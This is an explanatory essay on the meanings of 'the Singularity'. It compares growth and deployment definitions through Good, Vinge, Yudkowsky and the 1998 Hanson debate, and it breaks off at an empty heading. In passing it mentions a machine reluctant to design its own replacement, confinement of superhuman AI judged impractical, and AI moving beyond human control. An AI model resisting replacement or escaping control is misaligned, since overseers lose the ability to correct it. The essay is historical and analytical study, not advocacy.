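# What "the Singularity" refers to: the growth of machine intelligence or its action on the world

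## Four events that have been called the Singularity

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a hypothetical turning point at which machines overtake human intelligence and human life changes drastically as a result. Believers and sceptics mostly agree on that outline, but they disagree, often without noticing, about which part of it the name refers to. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that out-thinks every human being, then leaves it switched off. Some writers would say the Singularity has already happened, while others would say it will happen only when such a machine starts to change the world. Two people who disagree about this can expect the same future and still give dates for the Singularity that are years apart.

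Four events compete for the name. In the order in which they would probably occur, they are:

1. Creation: someone builds a superhuman intelligence, an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in practically all intellectual work.
2. Runaway self-improvement: AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same (the usual term is recursive self-improvement), and the process feeds on itself until intelligence rises very fast.
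3. Release: the organisation that built the system makes it available to people outside.
4. Large change in human affairs: the economy, science and daily life become something that earlier people would hardly recognise.

The Singularity Institute, a research organisation in California, defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" (quoted in Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, 2009). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) equates it with "a runaway intelligence explosion". Others use the term for a large change in human life. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) defines it as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization". The futurist Ray Kurzweil defined it in 2005 as a future period in which technology moves so fast that "human life will be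 irreversibly transformed" (reproduced in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*).

Hardly anyone uses "the Singularity" to mean release. Sandberg collected nine meanings of the term from the literature, and release is not among them. It still matters because it is usually how a machine in a laboratory comes to affect people outside it.

These four events fall under two definitions of the Singularity. On the growth definition, the Singularity occurs when someone creates a superhuman intelligence, or when such an intelligence begins a runaway rise. On the deployment definition, it occurs when people put superhuman intelligence to work and it changes the world. That process normally starts with release and results in large change. Few authors state the deployment definition outright, and more often a reader has to infer it from what an author would accept as evidence that the Singularity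 had come.

Runaway self-improvement involves both growth and action on the world. Intelligence grows, but only if somebody gives the finished model research to do and then builds what it designs. That is already a kind of deployment, even if it all happens inside the laboratory. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. An idea helps the research workforce "only once it has been deployed", and in their model any fixed delay before deployment, however short, keeps capability finite at every date. Growth is still extremely fast, and the result does not cover systems with an extra channel of instant feedback. Work of this kind is already under way inside laboratories. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's own measurement that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, though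 they warn that running time does not measure useful research.

How much the two definitions differ depends on whether the laboratory counts as part of "the world". If it does, self-improvement counts as deployment, and the definitions differ only over the time a finished system sits idle. If it does not, a developer could go through an entire runaway using its model only internally, and the Singularity in the deployment sense would still lie ahead. The narrower reading, which excludes the laboratory, is more useful because the broader one leaves little to argue about.

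### Where the word and the mechanism came from

The word and the mechanism have separate origins. The word goes back to *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article for a fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology and "changes in the mode of human life" seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

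The passage does not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann was working on a theory of automata in his last years. It describes a large change in how people live and what they care about, caused by technology in general. In the sentence before it, von Neumann worries that civilisation may stop prizing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". The passage is weak evidence because it is a single sentence of Ulam's recollection, published after von Neumann's death.

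The mechanism comes from the statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packed it into a few sentences, which come apart as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
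4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

An account in Gizmodo describes this as "a simple and elegant proof". The argument is elegant, and it holds as far as step 3. If people designed the first such machine, and it is a far better designer than people, then it should be able to improve on itself. The claim made with "unquestionably" is open to doubt. Each improvement has to help with the next one enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems, or the improvements will eventually stop. Someone also has to set the machine to work, because the argument shows only that it "could design" better machines.

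Good had been more explicit about this a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. People would educate it, explain how it was built, and then "ask it to design" a bigger and much more economical successor. He considered that a selfish machine might not wish to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Science develops explosively only after people make the request. Medicine then advances greatly every month, and the elimination of disease and the efficiency of robots bring overpopulation and unemployment. His guess for the date was 1978.

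The 1965 paper has the same order of events. In a sentence from organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, expected an intelligence explosion to follow, and added, "This will transform society in an unimaginable way." Of these steps, he named only the explosion, which is a growth in machine intelligence. But he opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine, and that makes sense only if people go on to use the machine in the world.

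Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Ulam's report in his 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, and named superhuman intelligence as the cause of the change.

### Infinity and black holes

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a finite, well-behaved value. For example, the expression 1/(T − t) has a vertical asymptote at the date T, growing without limit as the time t approaches T. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this shape to two millennia of population figures and found that the number of human beings would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time reported that year that von Foerster did not really believe this, and a month before the date Li and colleagues noted that the world population was still finite.

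Growth reaches such a point only if it compounds infinitely many times within a finite interval, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the term to the idea of exponential progress nearing "something resembling a vertical limit", but the resemblance is loose, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite on every date. Almost nobody predicts a true singularity for real machines. Sandberg includes "infinite progress" among his nine meanings but remarks that few, if any, find it plausible, and he complains that the name has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

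Ulam called the singularity "essential". In the theory of complex functions, an essential singularity is a point near which a function neither approaches a finite limit nor tends to infinity. In every neighbourhood of the point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Both mathematicians knew this definition, but we don't know whether von Neumann meant the phrase technically. If he did, it describes a future that nobody can extrapolate rather than a line shooting upwards.

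The asymptote can fit either definition, depending on what one plots. If one plots machine intelligence, the blow-up is an event in the growth of that intelligence. Von Foerster and his colleagues plotted human population, and an economist might plot output. A blow-up in either of those would be a large change in human affairs, however intelligent machines were at the time.

In 1983 Vinge compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", words quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* A black hole's singularity lies at its centre, where the known laws of physics break down, and around it is a boundary called the event horizon. Writers use two properties of this boundary separately. The first is that no signal from inside reaches an observer outside, which fits the idea that people cannot see past the arrival of minds greater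 than their own. The second is that nothing that has crossed the boundary can come back. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rely on this second property, at least in that paper's reading, when Musk places humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity" (February 2025) and Altman places it "past the event horizon" (June 2025). The paper takes the horizon to stand for the achievement of a system capable of improving itself autonomously, which matches the definition of the Singularity as growth in machine intelligence. The same metaphor could also describe a release that nobody can undo.

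### Yudkowsky's three schools

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that tried to separate the meanings because they had become confused. He distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, and forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive. This describes a trend rather than an event, but Kurzweil defines the Singularity by the transformation of human life, so the school belongs under large change, one of the four events.

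The event horizon is Vinge's idea and, according to Yudkowsky, the original meaning of the term. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so the future becomes different in kind once technology improves on those brains. The strong version holds that the future also becomes absolutely unpredictable, just as nobody could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing at its level. This claims too much, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Of the four events, creation marks the horizon, and the change in human affairs is what cannot be predicted beyond it. The chess comparison also assumes that somebody plays the machine, since Deep Blue makes no game harder to predict if nobody switches it on.

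Good and Yudkowsky both belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that minds improved by technology can improve the technology in turn, creating a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence arrives in a rapid surge. This runaway self-improvement is the clearest case of the growth definition.

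Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because it predicts what minds beyond human understanding will do. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress driven by much faster minds would outpace the old curve. Yudkowsky was therefore annoyed by people who mix the three together into "Singularity paste". Sandberg later reached much the same three groupings, and found that even Vinge's 1993 essay mixes several meanings.

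Yudkowsky also wanted a definition to come with premises and conclusions, not just mark a point on a curve. He cited an old definition of the Singularity as the moment when technological development is fastest, and asked what would follow from that. This is a fair test for the growth and deployment definitions too, because the choice between them is worth arguing about only if it leads to different forecasts or precautions.

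### An invented example

Some do, as a made-up case shows. A laboratory finishes a superhuman model in January 2031. From February, its researchers use the model to design successors. The laboratory releases the model in September 2031. In September 2034, faster economic growth becomes visible in the statistics. Years earlier, three forecasters had each predicted when the Singularity would happen. Ana chose the first half of 2031, Ben the second half, and Chloe 2034.

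| Event taken as the Singularity | Date in the example | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | January 2031 | Ana |
| Runaway self-improvement | February 2031 at the earliest | Ana, if the runaway starts by June |
| Release | September 2031 | Ben |
| Large change, judged by output | September 2034 | Chloe |

Ana wins under the growth definition, but if she meant runaway self-improvement, the result depends on when each model began to speed up the development of the next. The model's internal use from February is evidence only that it was helping with research. If the runaway began only in October, Ben would win on self-improvement too.

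The deployment definition does not settle the disagreement between Ben and Chloe. Ben has the better case if the released model began to change working life at once and the change only appeared in the statistics later, whereas Chloe has the better case if companies spent three years working out what to do with the model.

Small changes to the story separate the events further. If the laboratory keeps the model to itself and never uses it, Ana's event, creation, has still happened, and the others are still waiting for theirs. If the laboratory keeps the model but uses it to invent medicines, which it sells, human affairs may change enormously without any release. Release is therefore only a convenient sign of deployment.

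All three forecasters could have expected all these dates and still given different answers, but they would probably want different precautions. If the turning point is January, safeguards against theft of the model or its misbehaviour inside the laboratory have to be ready before training ends. Someone who puts the turning point in September can treat the release decision as the final check, and will be tempted to leave the hard questions until then.

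## Vinge's 1993 essay: superhuman intelligence as the cause of the change

Vernor Vinge says he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, in an account reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He then wrote a 900-word piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which he later listed in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the piece's best-known passage, he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that when they do, human history will have reached "a kind of singularity" and the world will pass far beyond human understanding.

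In that passage, the creation and the singularity happen at the same time. Vinge's evidence came from his own trade, science fiction. He thought that writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces today's warnings of human extinction to this piece and takes its mechanism to be recursive self-improvement, but the passage contains no mechanism. Vinge supplied one ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored.

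Vinge's 1993 essay established the term "the Singularity", but he used it for several events in a single chain. People still cite the essay as the place where the term got its "precise meaning", as the University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) does, though its usage is less precise than that.

### What "this event" refers to

Vinge opens by claiming that humanity is on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He identifies the "precise cause" as the imminent creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. His forecast concerns when these entities will be created, rather than when the resulting change will occur. He concluded that they would be created within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been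 making such promises for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if "this event" occurred before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge next asks what the consequences of "this event" will be. He expects much faster progress, including Good's self-feeding improvement, with each new mind arriving in less time than the last. He describes the outcome as an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control, and begins the next paragraph by saying that it is fair to call "this event" a singularity. The nearest thing the phrase could refer to here is the runaway, although two paragraphs earlier it meant the creation of superhuman intelligence.

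Vinge's third description of the Singularity concerns people's ability to forecast. He calls it a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". A model of the economy fails only when the economy stops behaving as it did, so on the natural reading the old models must be discarded when human affairs change, which could be some time after anyone builds the machine. Forecasters might also abandon their models as soon as they heard that the machine existed, but the "new reality" would not yet rule.

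Vinge gives two different accounts of the "essence" of the Singularity. When he contrasts his view with von Neumann's, he says the essence is superhumanity, without which ordinary technical progress would produce only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. Later he imagines a future in which hardware becomes very powerful but nothing ever "wakes up", and he says the essence is the "intellectual runaway" that this future lacks. The two accounts agree as long as superhuman intelligence always brings a runaway. A machine that surpassed every human being but could not design a better machine would fit only the first account. Vinge did not have to choose between them, because the future he imagines has neither superhuman intelligence nor a runaway.

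Vinge's later definitions lean towards the creation of superhuman intelligence. In the 2001 interview he said that the fundamental reason for the Singularity is that technology creates something smarter than human. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) used the name for the event in which people "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, and said that what follows is as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. A two-point restatement from 1998 also lists the creation separately from its consequences. In a later talk, Vinge (2010) recalled the window of 2005 to 2030 as a prediction about "the Singularity" itself, and he stood by it. The change of label doesn't affect the forecast if the Singularity is the creation of superhuman intelligence, but if it is the transformation of the world, he had made his forecast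 bolder, because the transformation would also have to happen by 2030.

The essay is therefore closest to the growth definition, with the creation of superhuman intelligence as the event. But Vinge chose the name to describe what happens to the world. When Vinge (2005) explained the name to a conference, he drew partly on physics and described a singularity there as a place where the rules profoundly change.

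### How soon is "shortly after"?

The abstract of the 1993 essay predicts that within thirty years people will have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that "shortly after" the human era will end. Vinge allowed almost no time for a government or company to hold back once it had the means, because he thought the economic, military and even artistic advantage of each advance in automation was so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. "Shortly after" therefore has to cover the decision to build the machine, the building, the runaway and whatever then ends the human era.

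In the body of the essay, Vinge asks what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity arrives. He answers that people will be in the "Post-Human era", which he can describe only by analogy. This wording places the Singularity slightly before the era it brings in. He also mentions a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take hours, and he expects developments that people had thought were a million years away to happen within the next century. These time scales are compatible, since a transformation may begin in days and continue for a hundred years, but anyone dating it would need to know which part counted.

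Vinge expects such speed because machines could run simulations much faster than humans can. Animals adapt hardly faster than natural selection allows, since each change has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can run through "what if" cases in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. With their faster simulations, machines would be as far removed from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. In a 2008 essay quoted by Gizmodo, Vinge added a comparison with fast-spreading malicious software such as the Slammer worm.

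Neither comparison supports a figure in days. Humans outpaced natural selection, but they still took many thousands of years to get from stone tools to cities. The worm spread quickly without becoming more intelligent, so it shows how fast software can act on a connected world, not how fast intelligence can grow.

How much the world would change, and how fast, also depends on the kind of superhuman mind. Vinge distinguished two:

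- Weak superhumanity is a mind of human quality that runs faster. His example is a difference in speed of a million times. Three weeks on the laboratory's calendar would then give the mind about 57,000 years of thought, and he guessed that it would burn out in a few weeks.
- Strong superhumanity is a mind of a higher quality, whatever its speed. He found it hard to say what this would be like, and explained it by imagining a dog's mind running very fast. A thousand years of a dog's life would probably not add up to any human insight, though rewiring the dog's mind first might change that.

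Weak superhumanity gives the better argument for speed, but only in work that is mostly thinking. A chemical reaction that takes a day would still take a day, which a mind running a million times faster than a person's would experience as about 2,700 years. Weak superhumanity is a poor argument for discarding all models, because a fast mind of human quality would presumably do what people do, only sooner. The claim that the future becomes unknowable depends on strong superhumanity. Vinge recognised that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but he thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from considering the strong kind, including minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves.

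### Four routes, and the signs along the way

The laboratory computer was only one of the ways in which Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come about. He listed four:

1. Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The interface between people and computers becomes so close that one may reasonably consider the users superhumanly intelligent.
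4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge called the approach that works through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely easier than pure AI, since in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Of the projects he discussed, the Internet was advancing the fastest, and he wrote that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

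These routes matter to the definition because in most of them a superhuman intelligence would be acting on the world as soon as it existed. An intelligence made up of the Internet and its users would be at work before anybody noticed that it was superhuman, and no organisation would control its release. People with enhanced minds would affect others in the course of their ordinary lives. Only a computer, built in one place by one team, could easily be superhuman and have no effect on anyone. The amplification routes also make the date of creation unclear. If users become cleverer with each improvement to the interface, somebody has to decide which improvement made them superhuman, and Vinge's phrase "may reasonably be considered" leaves that to judgement.

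Vinge expected signs long before the Singularity. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving truly productive work to a steadily smaller elite, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. Ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to enter the general culture. By 1993 he estimated the delay at about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", and he expected that other creative people would feel it too.

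All of these are changes in human affairs, and Vinge places them before the Singularity. He would treat mass unemployment as a symptom of progress towards the Singularity, while somebody who defined the Singularity as a large change in working life might say it had already begun. The symptoms are poor evidence of that progress, however, because ordinary automation could cause every one of them even if nobody ever built a superhuman mind.

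### When one event becomes several

Vinge could use a single name for the creation of superhuman intelligence, the runaway that follows and the end of the human era because he expected them almost together. In 1995 he told *Wired* (as reproduced by Elon University) that once people made machines smarter than any human, "that's it. That's the end of the human era". The events happen together only if the runaway is fast and the superhuman mind is in contact with the world while it happens. Vinge disagreed with the engineer Eric Drexler about the second condition. Drexler thought people could keep such a mind apart from the world and safely use its results, but Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical".

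When Vinge annotated the essay in 2003 for the version that appears in *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that the strongest argument against the Singularity is that people may never learn to organise powerful hardware so that it behaves in a superhuman way. He put this as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of a software system, E, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, H, so that E = k log H. Each doubling of H then adds the same amount to E, so hardware that improves exponentially yields software that improves only linearly. Vinge offered this as a way in which the Singularity might fail to happen at all. But machines under such a law might also pass human ability slowly and keep improving slowly, which would be superhumanity without a runaway.

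Klainerman doubts the runaway for a different reason in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. He argues that present systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but they do so under human direction, and a self-sustaining process is a radically different achievement. He compares it with the origin of life, since chemists have made many of a cell's components but still cannot assemble a working cell. The comparison shows that working parts do not guarantee a working whole. It is weaker as an argument against rapid growth in machine intelligence, because people could be part of a runaway. Improvement could continue if researchers supplied the steps that the machines could not, but only as fast as the researchers could do their share.

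Vinge came to treat the speed as an open question. In the 2003 annotations he described a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, and a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. Vinge (2005) said that a hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and a soft one years, with its exact beginning and end possibly "a matter of debate". In a soft takeoff, superhuman intelligence might be created in 2029 and the human era might end in 2090. People would discard their old models one at a time between those dates, and "the Singularity" would refer to a period.

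Suppose the runaway is fast but Drexler was right that it can be confined, so all of it stays inside a closed laboratory. Both things Vinge called the essence of the Singularity would have occurred, while economists' models would still fit the data from the world outside. The Singularity would then be over by his account of its essence, though the "new reality" he described would not have started.

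His argument about competition partly addresses this problem. A company that owned such a mind would have a strong reason to use it, and would fear that a rival was about to use its own. But a motive for using a machine does not determine how quickly its work takes effect. If people had to examine each result before acting on it, their pace would limit the pace of change, and the machine's creation and the transformation that followed could be far enough apart to need separate names.

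### Precautions before creation

The dangers Vinge put first come from the superhuman mind itself, not from customers who might misuse it. He complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own argument. An ultraintelligent machine, Vinge argued, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He considered physical extinction possible but thought it might not be the worst outcome. He used the way people treat animals as a guide to how stronger minds might treat weaker ones, and he imagined human-level minds serving as components of larger ones, some doing nothing but signal processing. Enhancing people did not reassure him either, because it could create "a rather sinister elite" whose members were shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. A machine built from scratch, he suggested, might turn out kinder.

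Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the Singularity, but he thought people could influence how it went. He wrote that "we are the initiators", with the freedom to establish the initial conditions. This implies, though he did not put it in these words, that people have to take precautions before they create a superhuman mind. If human control ends a month or a day after the first such mind appears, a review of whether to release it comes too late.

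Vinge expected the creation of superhuman intelligence to surprise even the researchers involved, whom he imagined protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Because they would not know which experiment would succeed, they would need safeguards in place before each one, including those they expected to fail. Vinge thought competition would discourage such safeguards. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so rivals would favour the more dangerous design. The worst case in his 2003 annotations is an arms race between two states, in which decades' worth of espionage happens in the last few hours and both sides surrender their judgement to very destructive goals.

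This advice depends on the same two premises as his account of a single event. In a 2008 interview, which Orban republished as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that if the transition takes years, humanity's actions in the meantime clearly affect the outcome. People could then correct some of their mistakes after superhuman intelligence is created. He was gloomier about a hard takeoff, which he called "quite possibly beyond any rational planning" in 2005.

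Early precautions are nevertheless safer for someone who cannot tell whether the takeoff will be fast or slow, because they are still of some use in a slow one, while precautions that wait for release are useless in a fast one. But people would have to design the early ones before they had a superhuman mind to study, and Vinge conceded that it may not be clear beforehand "what the right guiding nudge really is".

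## The 1998 debate between Vinge and his critics

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a discussion to examine Vinge's idea critically. He wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each of them. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the email list of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, meaning one that hopes to use technology to take people beyond their present limits. Hanson also invited Good, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, but none of them sent a comment.

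Hanson wanted to know whether Vinge was right, but much of the argument was about what Vinge had claimed. That makes it the fullest early discussion of what "the Singularity" means.

### Bostrom's three claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote one of the eight comments that More and Vita-More reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). He separated three claims that authors had attached to the name "the singularity":

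- Verticality: at some date, technology begins to develop extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: people create an artificial intelligence that is superhuman.
- Unpredictability: beyond some date, people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If superintelligence arrived and technology advanced rapidly, but people could still predict much of what happened, it was unclear whether there would have been no Singularity or one whose nature Vinge had misjudged. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question" and wanted it answered only so that people would stop talking past one another.

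Anyone who has to date the Singularity needs more urgently to know which claim the term refers to, because the claims could come true years apart. Superintelligence is the creation of a superhuman mind. Verticality is harder to date, since "technology" can mean the designs a laboratory produces or the machines people use.

Bostrom applied the word to two cases. In the first, people have mature nanotechnology, which can assemble almost anything molecule by molecule, but no superintelligence. He expected very fast progress but no singularity, because engineers would face huge design problems and need several years to switch most manufacturing to nanotechnology. In the second, people have superintelligence but no nanotechnology. Nobody could turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but he thought "there might still be a singularity", because important features of the world could change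 radically in a very short time, especially if one counts subjective experience and intelligent processing among them.

Under that last condition, thinking inside a machine is itself an important feature of the world, so a superintelligence that nobody consults changes the world just by existing, and the growth and deployment definitions refer to almost the same moment. Without the condition, the machine has to act through existing factories, laboratories and people, and they work at their own speed.

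Of the three claims, Bostrom doubted unpredictability most, and he regretted that some people had made it part of the definition. If nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He thought some things were foreseeable. A superintelligence would probably colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and unless its makers had made a serious mistake, it would have the values they gave it. A forecaster could therefore start from the values of the people likely to build it. On this view, the makers settle most of the future before they deploy it. But the exception for mistakes is large. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, and he found nothing implausible about it except that somebody would choose to build it.

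Hanson and Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, also disputed the claim that the future after the Singularity would be unpredictable. Vinge had said that posthumans would be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and groups of people already manage systems that no single member understands. He thought the future would be hard to predict, as usual, but not impossible. Nielsen added that a useful prediction only has to show that some outcomes are more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Physics and computer science would also limit what a superintelligence could do. For example, it very probably could not send a signal faster than light.

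Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and said that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view of superhumans plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human being, with an enormous amount of unconscious processing underneath that would look like extraordinarily good intuition. He still had a hunch that superhumans would be unknowable, but he was prepared to defend only the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". On the second day of the open discussion, Hanson replied that he could hardly object to that.

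### More's "Surge"

Max More, the philosopher who founded the Extropy Institute, had no doubt that people would eventually build AI of human level. He questioned two assumptions about what would happen next:

1. Once AI reaches human level, superintelligence follows quickly and more or less by itself.
2. Once a superhuman intelligence exists, it transforms everything within hours, days or at most a few weeks, and none of the old rules apply.

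More disputed the first assumption. He granted that engineers could easily speed up a human-level mind, but argued that a fast mind would still have to wait for experiments and would still have a limited imagination. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not used it to make themselves cleverer. He thought large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

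The comparison with cognitive scientists is not very strong, because programmers can copy software a thousand times, or alter it and run it again to see whether it works better, and cognitive scientists can do neither with a human brain. More had a stronger argument when he said that faster thinking would make little difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

He found the second assumption even more doubtful, and his reasons are his main contribution to the question of what "the Singularity" refers to. More argued that even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects on the world would be continuous. To change anything, it would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would mostly have to work at the pace of those slower organisations, and physical changes would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology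 already existed. More noted that businesses had used computers widely for decades, but productivity gains had become apparent only in the few years before the debate, as companies rebuilt their processes around the machines. Economists have since looked for a similar delay in productivity gains from AI.

More said that the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people, and that one or a few would not speed up the economy much. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a program that runs on one computer can run on a million if somebody supplies the computers. A lack of money might not hold back a superintelligence for long either. The need to build things, run experiments and get people's consent seems likely to hold it back for longer.

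More concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." Under the growth definition, the sudden appearance of a superintelligence would be a Singularity whatever its effects. More did not call it one because he expected progress in the world at large to remain far from vertical. He was therefore applying a deployment definition, though he never wrote one down.

### A jump in output, or faster growth

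Hanson doubted that intelligence would run away. He wrote that some people imagine an engineer that redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter, and assume that the next 1 per cent will be no harder than the last. On that assumption, each step takes less time than the one before. If the first step takes a month, the second takes a month divided by 1.01 and the third a month divided by 1.01². Infinitely many steps then fit into 101 months, so the engineer's intelligence would grow without limit in less than eight and a half years.

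The result depends entirely on how much harder each step is assumed to be than the last. If each is 1 per cent harder, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra intelligence, so every step takes a month and the engineer improves by about 13 per cent a year without ever reaching an asymptote. If difficulty rises faster than that, improvement slows down.

Hanson thought that improvements usually do get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. Students learn how to learn, but teachers cover the most valuable ideas early, so the returns to schooling eventually fall. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Better design tools made chip engineers more capable for decades, but transistor counts did not double any faster, because the chips became harder to design.

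Students are a poor analogy for a machine that redesigns its own mind, because schooling doesn't change the brain's basic design. The chip engineers are a closer analogy, because each generation of computers helped them design the next. That feedback produced steady exponential growth, which is fast by most standards but not an explosion.

Hanson's other argument would hold even if machines did become much more intelligent. Faster or cleverer calculation makes some kinds of production cheaper, but a single gain of this sort raises the world's output once and need not make it grow faster afterwards. Suppose the world economy grows by 4 per cent a year and superhuman machines double its output overnight. That gain equals about eighteen years of ordinary growth, but if nothing else changes, the economy then keeps growing by 4 per cent a year.

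He allowed that larger economies may grow faster, so a jump in size might also raise the growth rate. But that effect would have been at work for millennia, so the historical trend already includes it. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), published a few months earlier, described two modes of growth. People's impatience limits investment in the familiar slow mode, while the world's wealth is the only limit in the fast mode. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in roughly a century and a half, and a new technology could bring it sooner only by greatly raising the return on investment.

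In the open discussion, Hanson argued that the central issue was timing. Most thoughtful people, he said, would accept that their descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge expected much the same within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge's reason, as in the 1993 essay, was that machines could run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with processor speed. He objected that growth had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years, although the human brain ran at the same speed throughout. He also pointed out that growth had hardly accelerated over the past century, even though computers had become vastly faster.

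Hal Finney, whom Hanson had also invited, replied on the list that computers might not yet be powerful enough to make a difference. He also suggested that economic growth might be the wrong measure. Laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead, some hanging back and others trying to hold society together. Hanson answered that growth had long been like that, because there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice.

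Finney's suggestion is a practical version of the growth definition. If new ideas count as progress as soon as a laboratory has them, an explosion can happen without economists detecting it. If they count only once people use them, how fast people can absorb change limits the explosion too.

Hanson later used the word for an economic event that machine intelligence could cause. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he expected a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and wrote that the arrival of machine intelligence "could produce a singularity", by which he meant an overwhelming departure from the past.

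### Minds that nobody else notices

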